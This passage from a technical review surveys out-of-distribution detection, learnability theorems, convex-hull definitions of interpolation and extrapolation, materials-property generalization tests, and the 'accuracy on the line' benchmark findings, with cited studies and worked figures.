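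Results with language models were more encouraging. Plaut's group gave 12 models 144 tasks involving simulated tools and told them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that asks for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

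### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues think that improving the detectors would not fully solve the problem, because they don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A detector that uses a classifier's outputs measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and one that uses its activations measures whether they are far from those seen in training. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has whatever features distinguish cats from dogs.

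Their experiments show errors in both directions:

- Some familiar images look unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Output-based monitors could barely distinguish these photographs from images of new kinds of object, with an AUROC of about 0.6.
- Some unfamiliar images look familiar. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, and the monitors did no better than chance.
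- Activations can overlap. The team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, because nothing in training had required the network to tell dogs from cats.

The same happens with text. A language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another gave confident answers on two other datasets, and the monitors missed more than 90% of those inputs.

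Common remedies only partly help. Developers can add a class for "something else", but in one test that used cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class, the network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders and often missed hamsters and mice. Training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in new conditions by over ten percentage points. Detection improves with model size, but slowly. Measuring uncertainty about a model's parameters doesn't solve the problem, because that uncertainty vanishes with unlimited familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

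Another idea is to model how common each input is and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues show with a one-variable example why even a perfect model can be a poor detector. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width around 2. A correct model of the familiar values flags −2 as readily as 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.855. A rule that treats larger values as less familiar reaches 0.921, but choosing that rule requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar values lie.

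Engineers can reply that they care about wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar. Flagging an ambiguous familiar photograph is then useful, and accepting a new input is harmless if the system handles it correctly. Plaut's group found some evidence for this use of uncertainty in 15 language models. The probability of the chosen answer helped predict whether it was correct, even in models whose probabilities were too high overall. But relying on uncertainty misses the unfamiliar aeroplane that the classifier confidently calls a cat.

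### Detection in more accurate models

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether detection improves as classifiers become more accurate. The study used 56 versions of the image network ResNet-50, all with the same design and ImageNet training images but different training methods. It applied 21 detectors to each version, using eight sets of unfamiliar images.

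Among versions of the model no more accurate than the standard one (76.19%), the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs (rank correlation 0.38). Most of the versions below that level were trained against deliberate attacks, so this trend partly reflects one unusual training method. Above 76.19%, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.08), though the decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for at least one.

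Detection declines because of training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. These methods improve accuracy but also compress the network's activations and narrow the range of its outputs, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The decline is too small to suggest that accurate models are bad at detection in general, and the study covers only one network design, but it means that a developer who retrains a classifier has to test its monitor again.

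### What a detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any method could solve the problem. In their setting, a learner sees only familiar examples and must choose a rule from a set of candidates. Detection is learnable if, with more examples, the chosen rule approaches the best candidate at a guaranteed rate, whichever of the permitted distributions the inputs come from. Two of their theorems concern the rule's expected error:

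- If familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in any way, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all candidates draw the same line between familiar and unfamiliar.
- If the two never overlap, detection is still not learnable under three conditions. Every input must have some candidate that rejects it, there must be no limit to how many different inputs a candidate can accept, and the candidates must have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can split into two groups in every possible way.

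Two similar theorems cover AUROC. With overlap allowed, detection is not learnable if any two candidates rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Without overlap, it is not learnable if any input can be ranked as the least familiar, the candidates' comparisons have a finite VC dimension d, and there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. These conditions are easy to meet. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, and even when d is one million, the formula requires fewer than a billion possible inputs. There are more possible black-and-white images than that with only 30 pixels.

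Fang and colleagues also found settings in which detection is learnable. It is learnable, for example, when the input space is bounded, there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and some candidate comes arbitrarily close to the best result both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work in every setting.

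Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability used by Fang and colleagues, which requires one sample size that suffices for every permitted distribution. In the weaker version, called non-uniform learnability, the number of examples can depend on the distribution, and the learner may keep drawing them until it has enough.

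| What the learner can rely on | Learnable in the weaker sense | Learnable with a fixed sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually, within known limits | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
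| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, with two or more variables | No, with two or more variables |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a density, so none pile up on a boundary | Yes | No, with two or more variables |

The first row shows why detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If the learner has seen 1,000 familiar numbers, unfamiliar ones could lie in the gaps between them, however narrow. A rule that accepts the gaps may accept every unfamiliar number, and one that rejects them may reject almost every new familiar number. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). With one unfamiliar input in 1,000, this bound is 0.000999, compared with an error of 0.001 for a system with no detector. The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues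 that a finite VC dimension is enough when some candidate makes no errors.

In the second row, the learner can apply the distance rule for applicability domains, with the known distance as its cutoff. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with more examples it rejects fewer familiar ones. But it can need a huge number of examples. If ten variables each range from 0 to 1 and the known distance is 0.1, covering the whole range takes at least 9.8 million examples. The learner also has to know the distance in advance, which is information about the unfamiliar inputs that nobody has for a truly unmodelled case.

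Plaut and collaborators prove, under a similar condition, that a system can do nearly as well as its human mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. Their algorithm has to measure exactly how similar each situation is to earlier ones, a requirement Plaut calls unrealistic.

### Testing a detector on withheld data

Since no theorem covers the unmodelled cases, developers have to test their detectors, and they need unfamiliar inputs to do it. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest creating them from the existing data, in what they call an extrapolation test:

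1. Split the data into parts that differ in structure, for example by label, by statistical properties or by how a network represents them.
2. Declare one part to be outside the system's domain.
3. Retrain the same component on the rest.
4. Measure how often the detector flags the part left out.
5. Repeat for the other splits, and give a reason for any split that was skipped.

This test measures whether the detector raises an alarm on withheld inputs. It doesn't need the right answers for those inputs, unlike the earlier tests, which measured whether a system still answered correctly. The experiment with dogs has the same design, and a developer could have seen from the AUROC of 0.537 not to rely on that detector for new animals.

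A good result is harder to interpret. The retraining has to start from scratch, because a network pretrained on internet photographs was probably trained on pictures of dogs already. Developers who adjust the detector after each test may end up with one that works only on their own splits, so the catalogue calls for a record of such changes. The test also doesn't measure how often unfamiliar inputs will occur, so it can't show what share of alarms will be genuine.

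The main limitation of this test is that it can only use withheld inputs that someone has collected. If a company withholds all parcels of one shape from a sorting machine's training data and the detector flags them reliably, that is weak evidence that it would flag a person on the conveyor belt, which is the catalogue's example of an unexpected input in a controlled setting. Poretschkin and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a detector will work on other problems, even similar ones. Testing on ten thousand images of one withheld shape gives a precise detection rate for that shape, but it shows how the detector responds to only one kind of new input.

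## Whether interpolation and extrapolation can be told apart

Testers can use the three regions only if they can tell which one an input belongs to. Many researchers draw the first boundary with the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

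### How many points it takes to surround a new one

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 variables, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. Their theorem assumes that the training points and the new point are drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, they state, the probability that the new point falls inside the hull approaches 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and 0 if there are fewer. For d = 100, that threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points.

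The true number is far larger, as a short proof shows:

1. Let the ball have radius 1 and centre O. For each training point P, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from O to P.
2. The smaller balls together contain the whole hull. If a point X is outside the smaller ball for P, then X·P is less than X·X. If X is outside all of them, the same holds for every weighted average of the training points, so X cannot be such an average itself.
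3. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and therefore at most 1/2^d of its volume. With N training points, the hull fills at most N/2^d of the large ball.

With 10¹³ points in 100 dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their convex hull is below one in 10¹⁷. The quantity 2^(d/2) relates instead to how large a sample can grow before any of its points falls inside the hull of the others. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) proves that for d = 100, a sample of up to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ points has at least a 95% chance of containing no such point.

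Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the right count for a ball. When the number of dimensions d is high, a new point falls inside the convex hull of about (d/(2x))^(d/2) training points with probability e^(−x). Even odds (x = 0.69) in 100 dimensions require about 10⁹³ points. The count depends heavily on the shape of the data. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, list thresholds for a cube, which the table applies to 100 dimensions. All the figures are approximate because the formulas describe the limit of very many dimensions.

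| Training points drawn evenly from | New point drawn from | Training points needed |
|---|---|---|
| The corners of a cube | Anywhere in the cube | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| The whole cube | Anywhere in the cube | 10³³ |
| The whole ball | Anywhere in the ball | 10⁹³ |

Suppose a system extrapolates whenever an input lies outside the convex hull of its training data. For inputs in a cube, training points at the corners give the largest hull because they are farthest out. But no corner lies in the hull of the other corners. If a system's inputs are all yes/no answers, every possible input is a corner, so by this definition the system extrapolates on every input that is not in its training data.

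Real images are not spread evenly over a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also ran experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and ImageNet. They cropped each image to a central patch or shrank it, then counted how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. The share dropped roughly exponentially as they added pixels, and was negligible long before they reached full images. Since networks classify such images well anyway, they conclude that the hull is a poor guide to where a model will succeed, and call for a better definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

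The hull is still informative for some data with few variables. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) compared CIFAR-10 with a table of credit data. All the test photographs were outside the hull, at an average distance of 10% of its diameter. Only 54% of the credit cases were outside, at an average distance of 1.5%.

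### Interpolation along a curved surface

Suppose all inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and the training data are 1,000 evenly spaced points on it. Their convex hull is a polygon with 1,000 sides, so every other point on the circle lies outside it, but by no more than five millionths of the radius. In terms of position along the circle, each new point lies between two training points.

Many researchers think that natural images resemble the circle. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, because most combinations of pixels look like static. A network could then learn to flatten this surface and interpolate along it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) compares this view with the convex-hull result and concludes that "both accounts are probably right". If so, most predictions lie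 outside the hull but are close to interpolation on the surface.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such a surface in networks trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. A second network, called an autoencoder, learned to compress the 128 activations of the classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy nearly unchanged when it used the reconstructions. In this compressed space, almost all test images lay inside the hull.

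Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, found the opposite in the last hidden layer of another CIFAR-10 network, where every test image was outside. Balestriero and colleagues had tried something similar with an ImageNet-trained network, using 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 activations. The results for CIFAR images fit together once they are sorted by the number of coordinates:

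| Study | Coordinates used for the hull | Test images inside |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnasse-Gahot | 2 to 8, compressed | Almost all |
| Balestriero and colleagues | 10 activations | 92% |
| Bonnasse-Gahot | 16, compressed | About half |
| Balestriero and colleagues | 20 activations | 21% |
| Balestriero and colleagues | 30 activations | 0% |
| Yousefzadeh | All 64 activations | None |

Adding coordinates can only move points out of a convex hull. Yousefzadeh measured convex hulls among the raw activations, while Bonnasse-Gahot first reduced the activations to a few numbers, which makes points much more likely to fall inside. Reducing the pixels to ten random weighted sums, with no learning, is enough to put 89% of CIFAR test images inside the hull. The high share of points inside the hull in eight dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the network interpolates. The better evidence is that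 compressing the activations preserves the network's answers.

The two researchers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because neither found that the edge of the hull has much effect on the network. When Yousefzadeh moved each test image's activations to the nearest point of the hull, accuracy did not change. Doing the same with pixels cut accuracy from above 90% to 33%. For 78% of the test images, the hull was also closer than the nearest point where the network's answer would change.

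Bonnasse-Gahot compared the hull with a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest training point. In the 16-dimensional space, where about half of the test images fell inside the hull, correctly classified images tended to be closer to the training data than misclassified ones, whether inside the hull or outside it. Distance predicted errors in most of the networks, while being inside the hull helped in some but not reliably. The exception was a group of networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, for which some distance measures gave different results. All of the networks were small, so the result may not apply unchanged to much larger ones.

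Treating the data as points on a curved surface does not give a sharp boundary between interpolation and extrapolation, because the surface can't be observed directly and many surfaces fit the same finite set of points. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, adds that the distinction can be ambiguous even on a known surface. For example, a ring of points on a globe divides its surface into two finite parts, and either could count as the inside.

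### New materials that were not new to the model

Distance depends on how a model represents its inputs, and people may misjudge which inputs are far away. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested this on databases of computed material properties. The models predicted a compound's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. For each test, the team held out every material with a given feature and trained on the rest. The feature was a chemical element, a row or column of the periodic table, or one of three kinds of crystal symmetry. Three databases, each with 76,000 to about a million materials, yielded more than 700 tests of at least 200 materials.

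Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, which treats a crystal as a network of linked atoms, scored an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of training. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines decision trees, did so for 68%. When crystals with a particular symmetry were left out instead, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time. The models failed mainly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and for hydrogen and fluorine they did worse than always predicting the average. Some of these predictions were still useful for ranking. ALIGNN's estimates for oxygen compounds were too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.9.

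Li and colleagues then checked where the test materials lay in the model's representation. They placed all the materials on a flat map using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together. They estimated the density of training materials at each test material and counted the test material as outside the training data if the density was below 0.001. The table gives some of the results.

| Left out of training | Database | Test materials near the training data |
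|---|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

The map also separated good predictions from bad ones within a single test. R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds near the training data and close to 0 for the rest. The table suggests that success on materials with five or more elements was mostly interpolation, although other researchers had presented it as a new ability of large models.

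However, a flat map can make points look surrounded when they are not. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies in the hull of the others, but when Balestriero and colleagues mapped the corners with eight other methods, many looked surrounded. Li and colleagues measure density instead of hull membership, so their map only has to keep neighbours together, but they still have to choose a cutoff. Density predicts errors only on average, and some materials in dense regions had large errors. The team also tuned the models on random samples of the whole database, which gave the models slight access to the left-out materials.

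Adding training data helped only with the kinds of materials the data already covered. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds, predictions were already poor and got worse as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials. The error on hydrogen compounds in OQMD rose fivefold between 10,000 and a million training materials. The models had apparently become better fitted to chemistry without hydrogen, and they overestimated the energy of compounds that contain it. The error on held-out materials without hydrogen kept falling, so a developer who checked only that error would have missed the problem.

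The version published in *Communications Materials* (2025) keeps both conclusions. They also help explain an earlier finding from the same group, that models trained on the 2018 edition of the Materials Project could do far worse on compounds added by 2021 (Li, DeCost and colleagues, 2022). Three years of ordinary additions can be a harder test than removing a whole element from the training data, if the additions are farther from that data in the model's representation.

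### How the representation moves the boundary

No single property explained which elements were hard. Hydrogen is in a corner of the periodic table, but caesium is near one too and scored above 0.96. How a model represents the elements did matter. ALIGNN and the tree methods represent an atom by properties such as its row, its column and how strongly it attracts electrons. Magnesium is in the same column as beryllium and calcium, in the row between them, so the model can predict it from these neighbours.

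Another common method, one-hot encoding, gives each element its own variable, which is 1 if the element is present and 0 otherwise. If developers leave out magnesium, its variable is 0 in every training example, and nothing in the data links it to beryllium or calcium. Li and colleagues suspect a similar problem in a language model that reads the names of elements as text. It did well on ordinary held-out tests but did worst on most of the tests where an element was left out of training. In *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) found that replacing one-hot encoding with physical properties significantly improved predictions outside the training distribution, especially with small training sets.

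The same input can be an interpolation in one representation and something much harder in another. Freeborn cites an experiment by Gary Marcus in which a network learned to copy even numbers and then failed on odd ones. As a quantity, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But in binary, every even number ends in 0, so if the network takes binary digits as input, the last digit never changes in training.

### Directions in which the data never varied

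Ord calls this third kind of prediction hyperpolation. The definition uses the affine hull, which contains all weighted sums of the training points whose weights add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. For points along a line, the convex hull is the stretch between the outermost points, and the affine hull is the whole line. Predicting within that stretch is interpolation, predicting farther along the line is extrapolation, and predicting off the line is hyperpolation. For data on a curved surface, Ord suggests a similar definition, in which hyperpolation means predicting off the surface.

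One of Ord's examples is a curve that scientists have measured along a single line:

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

They want to know its value in a second direction, y, and every measurement was at y = 20. The simplest answer is that y makes no difference. But 400 is also 20², so the curve could be a slice through circular ripples:

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

Both rules fit every measurement. At x = 0 and y = 20 they both give 0.41, but at y = 22 the first still gives 0.41 and the second gives −1.00. Ord prefers the second rule, which describes ripples, because it replaces an arbitrary constant with a familiar formula for distance. In his view, hyperpolation is possible, but scientists can never choose the right rule from the data alone and have to rely on simplicity or other knowledge. Engineers can sometimes use a trusted theory to choose.

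If nobody recorded y, a measurement at y = 22 looks identical to one at y = 20, so its distance from the data is zero. The warm-air take-off had the same problem. Even if someone did record y, the dissimilarity index may still leave it out, because developers cannot rescale a variable that never changed in the training data, and nothing in that data would give it importance in the model.

Keeping y in the calculation would show testers that an input 2 units away is new, but not whether 2 units is far. They normally judge that from how errors grow with distance in the data, but here all the data have the same value of y. The same 2 units change the answer by 1.41 under one of the two rules and not at all under the other.

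When some data doesn't vary in a particular direction, a model can learn about that direction from other data that does. Ord's example is a single photograph, which contains no information about change over time. Video generators can still continue it plausibly, because they learned from many films how scenes change.

### A boundary for reporting test results

With only a few variables, such as speed and altitude, testers can use the convex hull of the training data to find combinations that the data do not surround, though they still have to look for large gaps inside it. With images, text or hundreds of sensor readings, nearly every new input falls outside the hull, so it cannot help testers decide which results to trust.

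Distance or density in the model's representation is more useful there, as long as testers treat it as a scale and measure accuracy along it. They could sort 10,000 held-out cases by distance to the nearest training point and split them into ten equal bands. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for each band of 1,000 cases is 4.3 percentage points. If the system must be right at least 90% of the time, a band that scores 93% does not yet pass, because its true accuracy could be 88.7%. Testers can then accept the bands that pass and make no claim about inputs farther away than any test case. After retraining, they must repeat the measurement, because the representation will have changed.

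Testers can use the same scale to check whether a test on withheld data is as hard as it seems. In the magnesium test, 76% of the materials were near the training data, so a good overall score mostly measures interpolation. Testers can report the score on the other 24% separately.

Whether an input beyond the training data is modelled depends on what people know about the domain, so testers cannot tell from its distance from that data. But they can list the recorded variables that stayed constant in training and have the system raise an alarm when one of them changes.

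## Whether accuracy inside the data predicts accuracy outside it

Experiments have often found that the model that does best on a held-out test also does best on data from outside the training source, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. The guarantee behind held-out tests does not imply this, because it covers only new cases from the same source. Where this pattern holds, developers can choose between models with far fewer labelled examples from outside the training data, which are expensive to collect.

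### A straight line through thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution and on examples from a different distribution, then plotted one against the other. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line.

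| Training data | What changed in the outside test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated objects | Lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |

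Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the training data moved it along the line relating accuracy inside the data to accuracy outside it. Model size fit the same pattern in *CNS-Bench* (2025), where larger versions of one image classifier lost less accuracy under disturbances, but their better held-out accuracy explained the advantage.

Even if accuracy inside the data strongly predicts accuracy outside it across very different models, it may not show which of two similar models will do better outside. Suppose the outside accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.995, the typical distance from the fitted line is 0.035, or about 0.6 percentage points for a model near 90%. Two leading models may differ by less than that.

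### The right ranking at a much lower accuracy

The line can predict which model is better without showing that either is good enough. Suppose model A scores 95% on the held-out test and model B scores 90%, which are 1.64 and 1.28 on the probit scale. If the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.5, their probit scores outside the data are 0.82 and 0.64, or accuracies of 79% and 74%. A is still five points better, but both models are 16 points less accurate than they were on the held-out test.

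A customer who needs 90% accuracy outside the training data should reject both models. On this line, a model would need about 99.5% held-out accuracy to reach that level. The customer can work this out only after measuring the slope, which takes labelled examples from the new setting.

### Why a line can appear, and what breaks it

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of two classes. In training, the classes are round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the new setting, the centres move to μ′ and −μ′, where μ′ = αμ + βΔ and Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. A linear classifier measures each input along one direction θ, of length 1, and chooses a class by the sign of the result. Its accuracies on the probit scale are:

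- inside: θ·μ / σ
- outside: θ·μ′ / (γσ) = (α/γ) × (inside accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. In d dimensions, a random direction Δ typically has a component of only about 1/√d along any fixed θ, which is about 0.003 for the 100,000 dimensions in the team's simulation.

The formula also shows how accuracies can depart from the line. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to hurt some of them much more than others. If a model was first trained on other data, that data may contain information about Δ, in which case the model's θ is no longer independent of Δ. Among models that identify animals in photographs from new camera traps, those pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not, but pretraining made no such difference for satellite images.

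The clouds also have to keep their shape. When the team added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

The most serious exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Varying the training images more reduced this spread but did not remove it. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals could have picked one that did about as well as guessing at the new hospital.

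### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

Researchers often use outside tests to find out whether a model relies on spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model learned to look for the tube. It could therefore miss untreated patients.

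*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks never test such shortcuts, although accuracy on the line seems to suggest that they rarely matter. Suppose, for example, that a classifier must tell cows from camels, and that cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model that uses only the animal's shape is right 85% of the time. A model that also uses the background is right 95% of the time when the animal is on its usual background and 45% of the time when it is not.

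| Animals on their usual background | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 85% | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 10% | 85% | 50% |

An outside test with 85% usual backgrounds ranks the models in the same order as the held-out test. The test differs from the training data, but the shortcut still works often enough that the model using it scores higher. The model that ignores the background scores higher only when the share of usual backgrounds falls below 80%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states the condition in general terms: outside the training data, the correlations that do not reflect causes must reverse or become sufficiently weak. When this happens, there is no strong positive relation between accuracy inside the data and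 accuracy outside it.

Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen's team audited fail this condition, since models still show accuracy on the line on them. The team calls such datasets misspecified. The later conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few that pass and recommends looking for natural interventions that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

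These datasets are misspecified only for measuring reliance on shortcuts. A developer whose satellite images will change as they did between 2013 and 2016 can still learn from Miller's test. The lack of a linear relation between accuracy inside and outside the training data also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests shortcuts, because adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened that relation too.

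### Subsets on which better models do worse

A benchmark can also show the line as a whole while containing many cases on which it reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure their held-out accuracy.
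2. Record which outside examples each model gets right.
3. Choose how many outside examples to select, and give each one a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights do not add up to the chosen number.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

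The table gives the largest subset the team found in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Outside data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
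| Camelyon17 tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models learned from four public collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality. The correlation between inside and outside accuracy was 0.86 on all the images from a fifth collection, but −0.60 on the selected 77%. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. Images without an abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole collection, so a different mix of normal and abnormal images does not explain the reversal.

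The trend on three-quarters of the data can be the opposite of the trend on all of it. A correlation measures how consistently better models do worse on the selected images, but not by how much, so the gap there may be small. Suppose the better of two models scores 70% on those images and the weaker one scores 71%. If they score 95% and 80% on the rest, the better model still scores higher overall, at 75.8% to 73.1%.

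Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the finding more strongly in an interview for Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. She said the model that does best on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages match the subsets in the table, but a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models. The correlation is evidence that better models tend to do worse on those images, but it does not mean that the best model came last.

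### Whether the selection creates the reversal

Someone who chooses the test cases can make a good model look bad. Suppose one model is right on 90% of images and another on 80%, and their errors are independent. The weaker model is then right and the stronger one wrong on 8% of the images. On a test made up of only those images, the weaker model would score 100% and the stronger one 0%.

Measuring the correlation on new models guards against this, because chance errors would not recur in models that were not used in the selection. New models could still share errors with the old ones if they were similar, so the team repeated the test with different families of networks. This changed the strength of the correlation in the X-ray data but not the conclusion. The reversal also remained when the team compared the models' ranks, so a few extreme models cannot have caused it.

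Other ways of choosing images did not produce the same result. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong. Choosing the images farthest from the training data, as measured by a separate image network, often gave a positive correlation too. Testers who sort cases by distance may therefore miss this kind of failure, because an image can look ordinary and still have a misleading background.

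The team also chose the subset of each size independently, and the subsets overlapped more than arbitrary choices would have. But it had more trouble explaining what the images had in common. The X-ray subset differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race, pleural conditions and the presence of medical devices. Where such records were missing, the team had language and vision models describe the differences, but the descriptions were unreliable.

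Wrong labels are another possible cause, since a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. It is very unlikely that 77% of the X-rays are mislabeled, but wrong labels might account for much of a subset as small as the 6% of sketches. The checks support a reversal on these particular images across many models, but they do not show that a shortcut is the cause in every dataset. In one version of the abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues call the usual positive correlation "often an artifact" of combining different examples. In the conference version, they claim only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

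### Estimating outside accuracy without labels

Developers often have many inputs from a new setting but no correct answers for them, so several methods try to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone. One of them, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), starts from a model's accuracy on held-out data, say 90%, and finds the confidence level that 90% of the held-out cases exceed. If only 75% of the new inputs exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Another method estimates accuracy from how often different models agree.

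In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models, from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The last column counts the methods that scored above 0.7.

| Outside test | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
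| ImageNet, newly collected | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Hair colour, blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, women who are ill (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

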